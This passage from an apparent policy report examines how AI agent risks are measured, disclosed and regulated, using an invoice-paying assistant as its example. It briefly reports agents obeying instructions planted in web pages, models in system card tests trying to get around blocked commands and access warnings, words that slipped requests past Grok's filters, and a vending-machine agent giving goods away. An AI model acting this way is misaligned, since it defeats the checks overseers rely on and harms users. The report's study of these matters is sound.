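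That last question affects whether anyone can count incidents. With the invoice assistant, the developer may hold the record of tool calls while the company holds the bank statements. The developer can then see that the assistant paid €7,840, but not that the bill was for €1,840. The company can see the overpayment but may not know whether the model misread the scan or the software passed on the wrong figure.

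Sharing information is also different from reporting an incident. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from the workshop, describes reporting as a formal notification to a government body about a qualifying event, and sharing as a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. Near-misses may be better suited to sharing, since many would not qualify for reporting.

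### A mile for agents

Driverless car crashes can be compared with the distance driven, but agents have no equivalent measure of use. Fortune reported in November that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the US, had found 82% fewer injury crashes over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 than comparable human drivers would have had. Waymo did the analysis itself, and the result depends on which human drivers count as comparable. But readers can see what the company counted and what it divided by, and an injury crash on a public street is hard to overlook.

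No single unit does the same job for agents. One tool call may read a calendar and the next may empty a bank account. Tasks are no better, because one may take two minutes and another several days. It makes more sense to choose a different denominator for each kind of harm:

| Harm | What to count | What to divide by |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments | Errors found by comparing payments with bills | Payments made, and euros paid |
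| Lost data | Deletions that nobody wanted | All deletions and overwrites |
| Hijacking | Planted instructions that the agent obeyed | Documents read from outside |
| Exceeding limits | Control incidents and near-misses | Hours of work without supervision |

The company could fill in the first row today because it has the bills and the bank statements. Checking a random sample of payments each month would find errors that nobody had reported. The company should check the bookkeeper's past payments in the same way, because a rate of one wrong payment in 1,000 is an improvement only if the bookkeeper's rate was higher. The hijacking row is harder to fill in, since an agent that obeys a planted instruction may leave no sign of it in its final message.

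Data covering a whole economy would have to come from many companies. Stein suggests that financial authorities could track agents' actions as a share of all transactions, and describes a trial of tool monitoring with the UK's financial authorities. Tracking this share would require banks to tell an agent's payment from a person's, which is difficult when the agent uses the same website as human customers.

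Any such rate also needs a date and a model version. Waymo can add up miles over several years because each software update leaves much of the driving unchanged, although even that assumption needs checking. The reruns by Zhao and colleagues showed that the assumption is less reliable for agents, so a company that switches models in March should start a new count of wrong payments then.

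## What do developers disclose about the systems they release?

A company choosing its first agent has no record of its own payment errors with agents, so it depends on what the developer publishes. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, is the fullest survey of what developers publish. It was first released in February 2026 and describes 30 agents as they stood on 31 December 2025.

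### How the AI Agent Index was made

The team used ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to search for candidates, which produced 95 names. It compared the list with other directories and consulted two specialists on the Chinese industry. To be included, an agent had to meet three sets of conditions:

- It had to act with some independence. For example, it had to choose its own tools, make at least three tool calls without help, and be able to change things on a computer.
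- It had to be prominent. High search numbers, 20,000 stars on GitHub, a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer that had joined certain safety or transparency initiatives was enough.
- Members of the public had to be able to use it for general tasks without programming skills.

The final list has 12 chat products, 5 agents that work mainly through a browser or a device's screen, and 13 platforms on which businesses set up agents. The invoice assistant wouldn't qualify because it does only one kind of work. Five of the 30 are OpenAI products, so the totals reflect large developers more than the whole market.

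Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, or 1,350 in all, using public documents, websites and demonstrations. They didn't test the agents' behaviour. Each researcher handled the same fields for every agent, and a second researcher checked the entries. They wrote "None found" if they found no public information, and "None" if they confirmed that something didn't exist. Developers then had four weeks to correct the entries. Only 23% replied, and only four of 30 sent substantive comments.

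### What was missing

Eight of the 45 fields concern safety: guardrails, sandboxing, risk evaluation, safety evaluations, third-party testing, benchmarks, rewards for reporting bugs, and known incidents. More than half of the entries in these fields were empty.

| Type of agent | Agents | Safety fields with no information | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 12 | 42 of 96 | 44% |
| Browser | 5 | 24 of 40 | 60% |
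| Business platform | 13 | 69 of 104 | 66% |
| All | 30 | 135 of 240 | 56% |

The order of the last two types is uncertain. In February, the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reported slightly more missing fields for browser agents (64%) than for business platforms (63%). An empty field isn't always the developer's fault, since an agent may have no known incidents because nothing has gone wrong.

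The missing test results are more serious. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and Staufer and colleagues found no information on third-party testing for 23. They documented such testing only for Claude, ChatGPT and OpenAI's Codex. For some of the others, the information is partial. HubSpot, for instance, had a security firm try to break into its Breeze agents but published neither the method nor the results.

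Developers cited a general safety framework for half of the agents. Such a framework describes how a developer intends to manage risk but contains no measurements of the agent. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* concludes that developers share far more about what their products can do than about safety. The gap is large for product features but narrower for measured results. Developers reported capability benchmarks for nine agents and internal safety results for five.

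Only four agents had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. That count depends on what qualifies as a system card, since the paper gives the number as two in one passage and Google lists the Gemini document among its model cards. Of the 13 most autonomous agents, these four were also the only ones whose developers disclosed any safety evaluation of the agent itself.

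Buyers may have little information about an agent's safety. For example, Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, carries out tasks without stopping for the user's approval, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation, third-party testing or benchmark results for it, although Perplexity had published research on defending against planted instructions. In 2025, outside security researchers showed that Comet could treat text on a malicious web page as commands.

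People who encounter an agent they didn't choose to use often learn even less. For 21 of the 30 agents, the team found no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with AI. Six agents identified themselves to websites much as an ordinary person's browser would. Only ChatGPT Agent cryptographically signed its web requests, which lets a site verify where they came from.

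### Why the model's card isn't enough

A developer that builds an agent on someone else's model can point buyers to the model's card. But the same model can behave quite differently in different products. The confirmation policy that cut unauthorised transactions in OpenAI's office tests also lowered the share of runs in which anything went wrong, for all four models:

| Set-up | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
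|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the confirmation policy | 19.7% | 13.5% | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| With the policy | 7.2% | 5.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |

Sol did slightly better than Luna without the policy and slightly worse with it, though these differences may be due to chance. The policy's effect on either model was more than ten times as large as the difference between the two models. A buyer comparing Sol and Luna would therefore learn more from whether the product includes such a policy than from the models' scores.

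The policy also helped with some harms more than others. The overall rate fell, but Astra leaked data in 4.3% of tests without the policy and 4.5% with it. These results give a company worried about leaks of its customer list no reason to expect the policy to help.

Safeguards can also distinguish products built on the same model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model released in two forms. Fable, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks.

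With business platforms, the customer makes some of the choices that determine the risk. HubSpot's customers set up Breeze agents by filling in templates and decide which actions need approval. Approval is on by default, but agents that start automatically when data changes can run without it. HubSpot can't foresee every use and its customers can't inspect the model, so neither has all the information needed for a hazard table like the invoice assistant's.

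### What a model's card can still show

The index also gives a good reason to read model cards. Apart from the Chinese products, nearly all the agents rely on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Since products built on the same model share its weaknesses, a few thorough evaluations can provide evidence about many agents. Staufer told the University of Cambridge that this dependence creates possible single points of failure, because a decline in one model's safety could affect hundreds of agents, but also creates opportunities for evaluation and monitoring.

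A buyer has to know which model is running to use this evidence. Nine of the 30 agents let customers choose between models from different providers, so those customers can look up the right model card. HubSpot's platform selects one of OpenAI's models automatically, which makes it harder to tell which card applies. The right card can help with questions about refusals and dangerous abilities, but the buyer still needs evidence about the product's permissions, memory and approval steps.

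### Text, tools and pictures in one system card

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September 2026, is a recent example of detailed disclosure. The table's count includes the evaluations in the card's chapters on model safety, robustness to attacks, health and hallucinations. It also includes the part of the alignment chapter that runs from the tests of obeying restrictions to the simulation of coding work. The four versions of one health benchmark count as a single test.

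| Kind of test | Number | What the tests cover |
|---|---|---|
| Text conversations | 10 | Harmful requests, needless refusals, hidden signs of danger, users under 18, two kinds of jailbreak, attempts to override instructions, health, mental health, factual errors |
| Tool use | 11 | Harmful requests to agents, two tests of planted instructions, blocked commands, warnings, a forbidden shortcut, false reports about code, a missing search tool, office tasks, a message board for agents, simulated coding work |
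| Image input | 1 | Forbidden requests that combine text and pictures |
| Audio or video | 0 | None in these chapters |

By this count, tool use gets as much attention as text, which is a big change from the surveys of 2023. Many of the tool tests also measure what the agent does when it meets an obstacle. In one test, after an automatic reviewer blocked a command, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs and Astra never did. In another, where the agent meets a warning or an access error, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI designed both tests after Astra's training was complete, so Astra can't have been trained on them.

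The image test is much simpler. It measures whether the model responds safely to forbidden requests that combine text and a picture. It doesn't cover guessing where a photo was taken, or questions that become dangerous only when paired with a harmless-looking picture. The count may slightly understate the role of images, since agents in the computer-use tests may work from screenshots.

Despite its name, OpenAI's system card reports many results for the model without the safeguards around it. The office tasks are an exception because they include the confirmation policy that users get by default. After publishing the card, OpenAI corrected Astra's health scores on 22 September and added an appendix on its Dots agents a week later, so citations should give the date of the version used.

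OpenAI has published separate cards for its image and video generators, so the zero for audio and video doesn't mean that it has never tested them. Google also divides its disclosures by product. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists one document for Gemini 4 Argon, updated in October 2026, and another for the Gemini 3.8 audio models, updated in September. Another Google DeepMind card covers Gemini Omni Flash, which takes text, images, sound and video and produces video with sound.

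Readers therefore have to look through several cards to find out what a developer has tested in each modality. Even then, the cards may not include tests of the combined system. If the invoice assistant uses a separate speech recogniser, one card may report how often the recogniser drops a word and another how often the agent makes unauthorised payments. Neither would show how often the agent makes a payment because the recogniser dropped the word "don't".

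### What organisations tell the OECD

The OECD, an international organisation of mostly wealthy countries, collects reports under the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 launched in 2023. It revised its questions in 2026, partly because the use of agents was growing. Several questions now have both tick boxes and space for a description. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* counts 31 reports submitted between June and September 2026, compared with 25 published in 2025 under the earlier questions.

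The December findings on agents come from OECD's *Governing agentic AI*:

| What organisations reported | Number | Share of those with agents |
|---|---|---|
| They build or deploy agents | 26 of 31 | |
| They have specific practices for identifying risks from agents | 20 of 26 | 77% |
| They describe how agents fit into risk management over a system's life | 16 of 26 | 62% |
| They describe assessing the whole system as well as the model | 8 of 26 | 31% |

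The assessments in the last row cover tools, data, memory, connected systems and the work the agent supports. One of the organisations that described examining what each tool could do without human action was a micro-enterprise, so small size isn't necessarily an obstacle. The share of organisations that assess whole systems may be higher than 31%, because some may do so without describing it in their reports.

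These figures may look better than those for the industry as a whole, since participation is voluntary and careful organisations have more reason to take part. The OECD publishes the full responses under each organisation's name, which exposes them to public criticism, but it points out that taking part doesn't mean complying with other frameworks. Brookings, a US research institute, reviewed the reporting framework and said verification of the information could be stronger. The OECD plans a fuller analysis of reports submitted by 15 January 2027.

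The 77% is consistent with the AI Agent Index, which found published internal safety results for only five of 30 agents. The OECD asks organisations what they do, while the index is based on evidence about particular products. A developer can truthfully report that it looks for risks from agents without publishing its findings.

### Untested or undisclosed?

A developer may have tested a model even if it hasn't published documentation of the tests. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. Google said that it had tested the model before release and would publish more documentation. Outsiders couldn't check the claim about testing. Google has since published a card for the model.

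When most developers publish no test results, the lack of published results can be only weak evidence that a particular developer hasn't tested its agent. Suppose that 60% of developers test their agents and a third of those publish the results. Then 20% of all developers publish results, and half of the other 80% have also run tests. Learning that a developer has published nothing lowers the chance that it has tested its agent only from 60% to 50%. If it has run tests, not publishing them may be a stronger sign that the results were bad, since developers have less reason to publish bad results.

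*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers issued when they released models, and 183 later sources, mostly by outsiders. Developers reported little about social impacts, and their reporting had declined in areas such as bias and environmental costs. Outsiders covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly, but only developers have authoritative information on some matters, such as the origin of the training data. In interviews, developers indicated that such disclosures often had low priority unless they helped with sales or legal compliance. The study left out products built on the models, so its findings may not apply equally to agents.

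None of these sources can fully separate missing tests from missing disclosure, but some come closer than others:

| Source | Can it tell "not tested" from "not disclosed"? |
|---|---|
| AI Agent Index | Only where an entry is "None", meaning confirmed absence. "None found" leaves both possibilities open |
| System card | Only if the developer states that it didn't run a test |
| OECD reports | Partly, if an organisation says it lacks a practice. A missing description leaves both possibilities open |
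| Interviews by Reuel and colleagues | They help explain why developers don't report, but can't settle the question for a particular agent |

A buyer can reduce the uncertainty by asking whether the developer tested the product with the tools and permissions the buyer will use, and by requesting the results. Checking the developer's answer requires access to internal records. Canada's privacy commissioner, for example, could identify a gap in xAI's assessment of Grok because its investigation examined what the company had assessed.

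## What do laws and standards require?

Canada's privacy commissioner could examine xAI's assessment of Grok because Canadian privacy law gave the commissioner the power to investigate. Whether a developer or deployer has to assess risks at all can depend on the model, how people use the system, the content it produces, or whether it is an agent. The EU's AI Act, the broadest binding law on the subject, uses the first three criteria.

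| Trigger | Binding rules | Voluntary instruments |
|---|---|---|
| The model | EU duties on general-purpose models, California's frontier-model law | EU code of practice for general-purpose AI |
| The use | EU duties on high-risk systems, from December 2027 | |
| The system is an agent | None in the EU Act | Singapore's framework, NIST's work on agents |
| The content | EU marking rules and bans, California's marking law | EU code on marking AI-generated content |

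### Duties that follow the model

The EU AI Act calls a model general-purpose if it can competently do a wide range of tasks and other companies can build it into many products. Its developer must give those companies enough information for a "good understanding" of what the model can and can't do. If the model poses "systemic risk", the developer must also evaluate it, including by attacking it, reduce the systemic risks found, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers for breaching them since 2 August 2026.

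The details of testing are in a code of practice from July 2025. The code is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. Meta declined to sign it in 2025, so it has to show compliance in some other way.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes the code's two methods for identifying systemic risks. In the first, the developer starts from the model's capabilities, works out what harm they could cause, and checks whether that harm meets the Act's criteria. The second is a fixed list of four risks that every developer of such a model must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

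The code requires evaluators to test a model with tools and scaffolding like those it will have in use, so a developer whose customers run the model as an agent can't rely on typed questions alone. The code also lists collusion with other AI systems as a source of risk. After testing, the developer has to model scenarios, estimate the harm and decide whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for what the tests may have missed. Outside evaluators also take part. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer has to restrict the model or withhold it.

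The code gives developers more discretion over images and sound. They must document the model's input and output modalities, but their evaluations need to cover only the modalities relevant to a systemic risk. For example, a persuasive synthetic voice could be relevant to harmful manipulation. But a developer could follow the code without measuring how often a model misreads scanned invoices, because those errors aren't relevant to any of the four listed risks.

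California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, also applies to models. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that lists the model's output modalities and summarises their assessment of catastrophic risks.

Both laws require incident reports. The EU code sets deadlines of two to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, but most of its reportable incidents involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk. The breach of Australia's Medicare portal would probably not have qualified. These deadlines also start only when the developer learns of the incident, so they would not have shortened the two months OpenAI took to discover the breach.

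### Duties that follow the use

Most of the Act's other duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its intended use falls in one of eight areas, such as education, employment, credit or the courts.

These duties are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the rules for the eight areas now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for regulated products on 2 August 2028. A system in one of the eight areas that is on the market by 2 December 2027 is exempt unless its provider substantially modifies it afterwards. An agent that gets new tools or a new model every few months may not stay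 exempt for long, although regulators and courts will have to settle how much change counts as substantial.

Once the rules apply, the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) must manage risks throughout the system's life. It must also make the system suitably accurate, robust and secure, and design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, keep its logs and monitor how it works.

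A general-purpose agent is hard to classify because it has no single intended use. Gardhouse and colleagues report that draft Commission guidelines from May 2026 would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer would not be enough if the same materials showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable. If the final guidelines keep this rule, whether a personal agent is high-risk could depend on how its developer words its marketing.

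#### The invoice assistant under the Act

Suppose a software firm builds the invoice assistant on a leading developer's model and sells it to the company for paying bills and nothing else. Paying suppliers isn't in any of the eight areas, so the assistant isn't high-risk. These are the main duties that remain:

| Who | Main duties in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The model's developer | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, inform the software firm about the model |
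| The software firm | Make sure people know they are dealing with AI, mark generated text and speech, support its staff's understanding of AI |
| The company | Support its staff's understanding of AI, disclose any deepfakes it makes |

No law or standard in the table requires anyone to measure how often the assistant pays the wrong account or obeys instructions hidden in an invoice. But the firm's duty to tell people they are dealing with AI is a real change, since Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of telling people this by default for most of the agents in their index.

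If the company also had the assistant judge whether self-employed suppliers are creditworthy, it would count as the provider of a high-risk system from December 2027, because it would have changed what the system is for. Assessing a person's credit is one of the listed high-risk uses, though detecting fraud is not. Under the amended Act, Gardhouse and colleagues explain, the software firm would have to share documentation, explain the system's known failure modes and give the company technical access for testing. The firm would not have these duties if it had clearly specified that nobody should adapt the assistant for high-risk uses. In that case, the company might have a provider's duties without the information it needs to meet them.

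Incident reporting depends on the same classification. Providers of high-risk systems will generally have 15 days to report a serious incident, such as serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights, and 10 days if someone has died. Overpaying a bill by €6,000 would be very unlikely to count as a serious incident. If the assistant emailed the customer list to a stranger, EU data protection law would already require the company to notify the authorities within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the leak was unlikely to put anyone at risk.

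Supervision is also split between the Commission's AI Office and national authorities. The AI Office oversees general-purpose models and most systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer. Those systems would include OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse. National authorities would oversee the software firm and the company. A national authority that spots a problem with Dots can ask the AI Office to act, and the office has up to four months to say whether it will. METR estimates that the length of task agents can complete doubles in less than four months.

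### Does the Act fit agents?

*Ahead of the Curve* (Oueslati and Staes-Polet, 2025), a report from the policy organisation The Future Society, argues that the Act already covers agents through its duties on the models they run on and on high-risk uses. A later paper by Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt builds on that report's reading of the definitions, but concludes that a framework designed for conventional AI can be ill-suited to agents. The two papers therefore differ more over how much the Act's duties achieve than over whether the Act applies.

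The Act's definition of an AI system supports the earlier report. The definition covers systems with "varying levels of autonomy" whose outputs can influence "physical or virtual environments", which describes an agent well.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act tacitly assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable after release. The text only partly supports this. Article 9 requires risk management to be continuous and regularly updated, which suits a system that acquires new tools. But it covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. Gardhouse and colleagues infer that Article 9 would miss many harms that emerge from an agent's interactions with the world and that the provider did not foresee.

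They also consider accuracy a poor standard for agents, because many tasks have no single correct answer. Their example is an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance and has to balance efficiency, fairness and local policy. That is a good objection for the housing agent but not for the invoice assistant, since a bill has a correct total and a correct payee.

Article 15 of the Act requires systems to be resilient to errors that arise from their interaction with people or other systems, and to outsiders' attempts to alter what they do, including through planted instructions. Regulators can therefore require more on robustness than Gardhouse and colleagues suggest. They say that the Act treats robustness mainly as resistance to technical faults, with backups and fail-safes as the remedy, but Article 15 mentions backups only as something a provider "may" use. How much testing the article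 requires in practice will depend largely on the technical standards.

The criticism is strongest for deployers. The company decides which tools the assistant has, how much it can pay and who approves new payees, and the hazards described earlier came largely from those choices. But Gardhouse and colleagues find that deployers' only duties for keeping a high-risk system's performance up to standard are to log and monitor. Deployers must also assign trained overseers, which helps somewhat, but the assistant can still have far too many permissions.

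A larger gap is that these duties cover few agents. Gardhouse and colleagues open with an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran an office vending machine. A later version at the *Wall Street Journal* lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Running a vending machine isn't a listed high-risk use, so Articles 9 and 15 would not apply to an agent sold only for that purpose. Most of the paper analyses high-risk agents that run on a systemic-risk model, the combination for which the Act requires most. For an ordinary business agent, The Future Society's argument holds mainly for the underlying model, where the duties concern catastrophes rather than wrong payments.

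### Guidance for agents as such

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* starts from the fact that a system is an agent. Singapore released it in January 2026, and following it is voluntary. It defines agentic AI as systems that use agents to plan across multiple steps towards a goal, while acknowledging, as Raji and Bashir note, that nobody has agreed on what an agent is. For a deployer, its advice amounts to these steps, shown here with the invoice assistant:

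1. **Decide whether the task suits an agent.** The company considers how much error it can tolerate, what sensitive data the assistant would reach, whether it can change things or only read them, and whether anyone could reverse its actions.
2. **Limit what it can do.** The assistant gets only the tools and data it needs, an identity of its own so that its actions are traceable, and a way for staff to shut it off.
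3. **Make people responsible.** The company settles who answers for what, including in its contract with the software firm. It chooses the points at which a person must approve, such as a first payment to a new supplier, and checks that approvers are still paying attention.
4. **Test the whole system.** Tests cover whether the assistant completes its tasks, follows company policy and calls its tools correctly, over full workflows and varied inputs.
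5. **Release it gradually and monitor it.** The assistant might start with small bills from a few known suppliers, with alerts for unusual behaviour.
6. **Inform and train the people who use it.** The bookkeeper learns what the assistant can do, what data it uses and how to spot its typical mistakes.

The framework covers most of what a careful assessor would list, and it covers wrong payments more fully than the binding EU Act does. Its weaknesses are that companies can ignore it and that it sets no pass mark, so a company could complete all six steps and still release an assistant that makes too many errors.

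Raji and Bashir wrote that Singapore's framework appeared to be the only formal one explicitly addressing agentic AI. This was defensible in early 2026 if "formal framework" means government guidance on governing agents in general. OWASP had already released two guides to agent security, but it isn't a government and its guides are narrower. By December the claim was out of date because NIST, NSA and CISA had published their voluntary incident practices for agents in October.

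#### NIST's work on agents

In February 2026, NIST launched a programme on AI agents with three strands: industry-led standards, open protocols, and research into agents' security and identity. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes the resulting guidelines as voluntary. The work on identity matters for an agent that spends money, because a bank can apply different limits to the agent's instructions and a bookkeeper's only if it can tell them apart. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued that work in October.

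The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the NIST centre that runs the programme and ran the hijacking tests described earlier, became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) during the year. The new name reflects an executive order by President Trump that renamed AI "super intelligence". *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) reports that the order was also changing NASA's communications and computer systems. Anyone searching for US guidance on AI agents now has to look under both names. The centre's leadership may also change. *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026) relays a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials.

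NIST's publications on evaluation show how far official practice has moved beyond chatbots:

| Date in 2026 | Publication | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January | Draft practices for automated benchmarks | Language models and agent systems |
| 7 August | TEVV-Athlon, a framework for assessing real-world impact | Many kinds of AI, including multimodal and agentic systems |
| 9 November | Draft classification of attacks and defences | Attacks on agentic systems |
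| 24 November | Draft practices for measuring uplift | How much AI adds to what people can do |

The January draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft also applies to agents, although its formal title mentions only language models. The three drafts could still change, and NIST (2026) is taking comments on the classification of attacks until 18 December.

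In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published a best-practice document on evaluations that excludes agent evaluations. The network explains that these raise extra questions about reliability, scaffolding and sandboxes, and refers readers to NIST's draft and METR's protocol. This is reasonable for a short document, but it means that anyone evaluating agents has to combine advice from several sources.

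None of this NIST work is binding. But under a California law in effect since January 2026, a company sued over harm from an AI system it developed, modified or used can't defend itself by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. The law doesn't require a risk assessment, but it gives companies more reason to test their agents and take the NIST work seriously.

### Duties that follow the content

Legal duties are clearer for generated images, audio and video than for agents. Under Article 50 of the EU AI Act, providers have to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that software can read. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), this duty applies from 2 August 2026 to systems that enter the market on or after that date, and from 2 December 2026 to older ones. People and companies that use AI to make deepfakes have to disclose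 that the content is artificial. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that Commission guidelines and a voluntary code of practice on marking are available to help with compliance.

The marking duty covers the invoice assistant's emails and any voice messages it generates. This duty gives the company little protection against a fraudster who clones a supplier's voice. The fraudster will ignore the duty to disclose, and the mark added by the voice generator helps only if it is still detectable over the phone and the company has software that checks for it.

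California's AI Transparency Act has a similar aim but a narrower scope. Its marking rules cover images, video and audio but not text, and apply to generators with more than a million monthly users. Providers must embed hidden information about an item's origin, offer users a visible label and supply a free detection tool. Lawmakers moved the law's start date to August 2026, the same month the EU's marking duty starts.

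Since 2 December 2026, the EU has also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate material of identifiable people without their consent. Violations can bring the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

The bans apply to tools designed for such material, but also to a general image generator if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Under the introductory recitals, which guide interpretation but create no duties of their own, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material. A provider can hardly demonstrate that without testing, so the bans in effect require providers to assess this risk, even though they don't mention risk assessment.

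Under the recitals, providers should also plan for foreseeable ways to get around their safeguards without significant technical changes, such as the innocent-looking words that got requests past Grok's filters. Providers that keep control of a system, for instance by running it on their own website, may have to monitor reports of misuse and correct the problems they find.

Many of the Grok pictures would still fall outside the ban on intimate material. The ban covers exposed intimate parts and sexually explicit activity, and the recitals exclude realistic partial nudity that doesn't reveal intimate parts. The ban would therefore not cover a picture of a real woman in a bikini she never wore, though the picture might break privacy law. A provider that tested only for what the ban covers would miss much of what the victims complained about.

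According to the recitals, the ban on child sexual abuse material should not prevent legitimate red-teaming to check compliance where national law provides a defence for such testing. Whether testers can rely on this therefore depends on the country.

In the US, the federal Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove these images within 48 hours of a valid request. Removal can limit how far an image spreads, but the Act doesn't require anyone to test the generator that made it.

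When a generator is part of a very large platform, as Grok is on X, the AI Office enforces the EU bans. It looks first to the risk assessment that the Digital Services Act already requires from the platform, though X's published reports had left Grok out.

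## Which proposals could close the gap?

Researchers, professional evaluators and companies have proposed several ways to get the evidence that the law doesn't require. A rival proposal is to spend less effort on measuring AI systems and more on restricting what they can do.

| Proposal | Who would do the work | How far anyone has tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Assess each deployed system, and again after changes | The deployer, with the developer's help | 8 of 26 organisations with agents described assessing whole systems to the OECD |
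| Share and maintain test environments | Government institutes and researchers | Nine institutes and government offices tested agents together in 2025 |
| Give outside assessors internal access | Non-profits, consultancies and governments | METR examined several leading developers in 2026 |
| Study the people who use the systems | Universities and large deployers | Mostly for chatbots |
| Narrow the permissions | Deployers and makers of agent software | Common, though few publish evidence that their limits work |

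### Testing the deployed system, and testing it again

Letting the invoice assistant edit supplier records opened a gap in the approval rule that only a test of the deployed system could have found. Because only the company knows all the tools, permissions and rules in use, it has to do part of the risk assessment itself.

Some of that work takes little time. If preparing a test invoice with a known total takes four minutes, 300 of them take 20 hours, and the company can reuse them. Building a working copy of the bank connection and the supplier database costs far more than preparing the invoices, and many small companies could not afford it. But the software firm that sells the assistant could build one copy for all its customers. If the copy cost €60,000 and the firm had 400 customers, each customer's share would be €150. A company with an unusual set-up would still have to pay for its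 own tests or do without the riskier permission.

Repeating every test after every change would be wasteful. A more practical schedule ties the tests to the change:

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| The developer replaces the model | Everything, starting with routine invoices |
| The assistant gets a new tool or permission | The new permission together with each existing one |
| It starts to accept voice messages | Misheard amounts, and harmful or planted instructions in speech |
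| The approval screen changes | Whether bookkeepers still notice errors |

Eight permissions form 28 pairs, and a ninth adds eight more, so the company has only the eight new pairs to check instead of all 36. Checking those pairs would have caught the gap in the approval rule, although some dangerous combinations need three or more permissions. The schedule also fails if the developer replaces the model without telling anyone, so the company should require notice in its contract.

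### Lessons from aircraft, medicines and cars

In their 2025 paper on evaluation science, Weidinger and colleagues extend the comparison with medicine to aviation, where engineers first test designs in simulation. Lessons from use after release can also improve the next round of tests. For example, a US database of medical device failures showed that some devices failed for patients of certain races, which informed new guidance on who should take part in trials. A company could similarly add every invoice its assistant misreads to its test set.

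The history of car safety shows that evaluators may have to change what they measure. Early efforts tried to reduce drivers' mistakes through licences and laws against drunk driving. As deaths kept rising, attention moved to how well cars protect their occupants in a crash, and European rules later added protection for pedestrians and cyclists. Weidinger and colleagues cite a US government estimate of 613,501 lives saved between 1960 and 2012.

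The comparison fails over time because a medicine keeps its formula, so evidence about it accumulates for decades, whereas an AI model can be replaced within months. At 10,000 invoices a month, the invoice assistant would have to work without an error for three months to rule out an error rate of 0.01%. If the developer replaces the model every three months, the evidence stops applying just as it becomes sufficient. Generative AI is also open-ended, unlike an aircraft, which has a narrow purpose. Even so, staged release and incident reporting make sense for agents.

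### Shared test environments

A shared test environment is a set of tasks, tools and scoring rules that many testers can run. Companies would not each have to build their own, and results would be easier to compare.

These evaluations also need funding. Weidinger and colleagues report that running HELM, a broad set of language-model tests, once on 30 models cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and took 20,000 hours of computing on A100 chips for the open ones. Older language tests ran on a laptop in a few hours. Test environments for agents also need maintenance, because the websites and software they imitate change.

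#### What nine governments' testers learned

The best trial so far is an exercise by an international network of government AI institutes. Testers from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK took part, mainly to improve the testing methods rather than to rank models. The network published the results on 17 July 2025 (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network*, 2025), and *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account.

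One part of the exercise covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The team adapted 156 tasks, mostly from public benchmarks, and translated them from English into eight languages. Two unnamed models acted as agents with simulated tools. Two other models judged the results, and people then judged them separately.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average pass rate | 46% | 23% |
| Range across languages | 33% to 57% | 14% to 35% |

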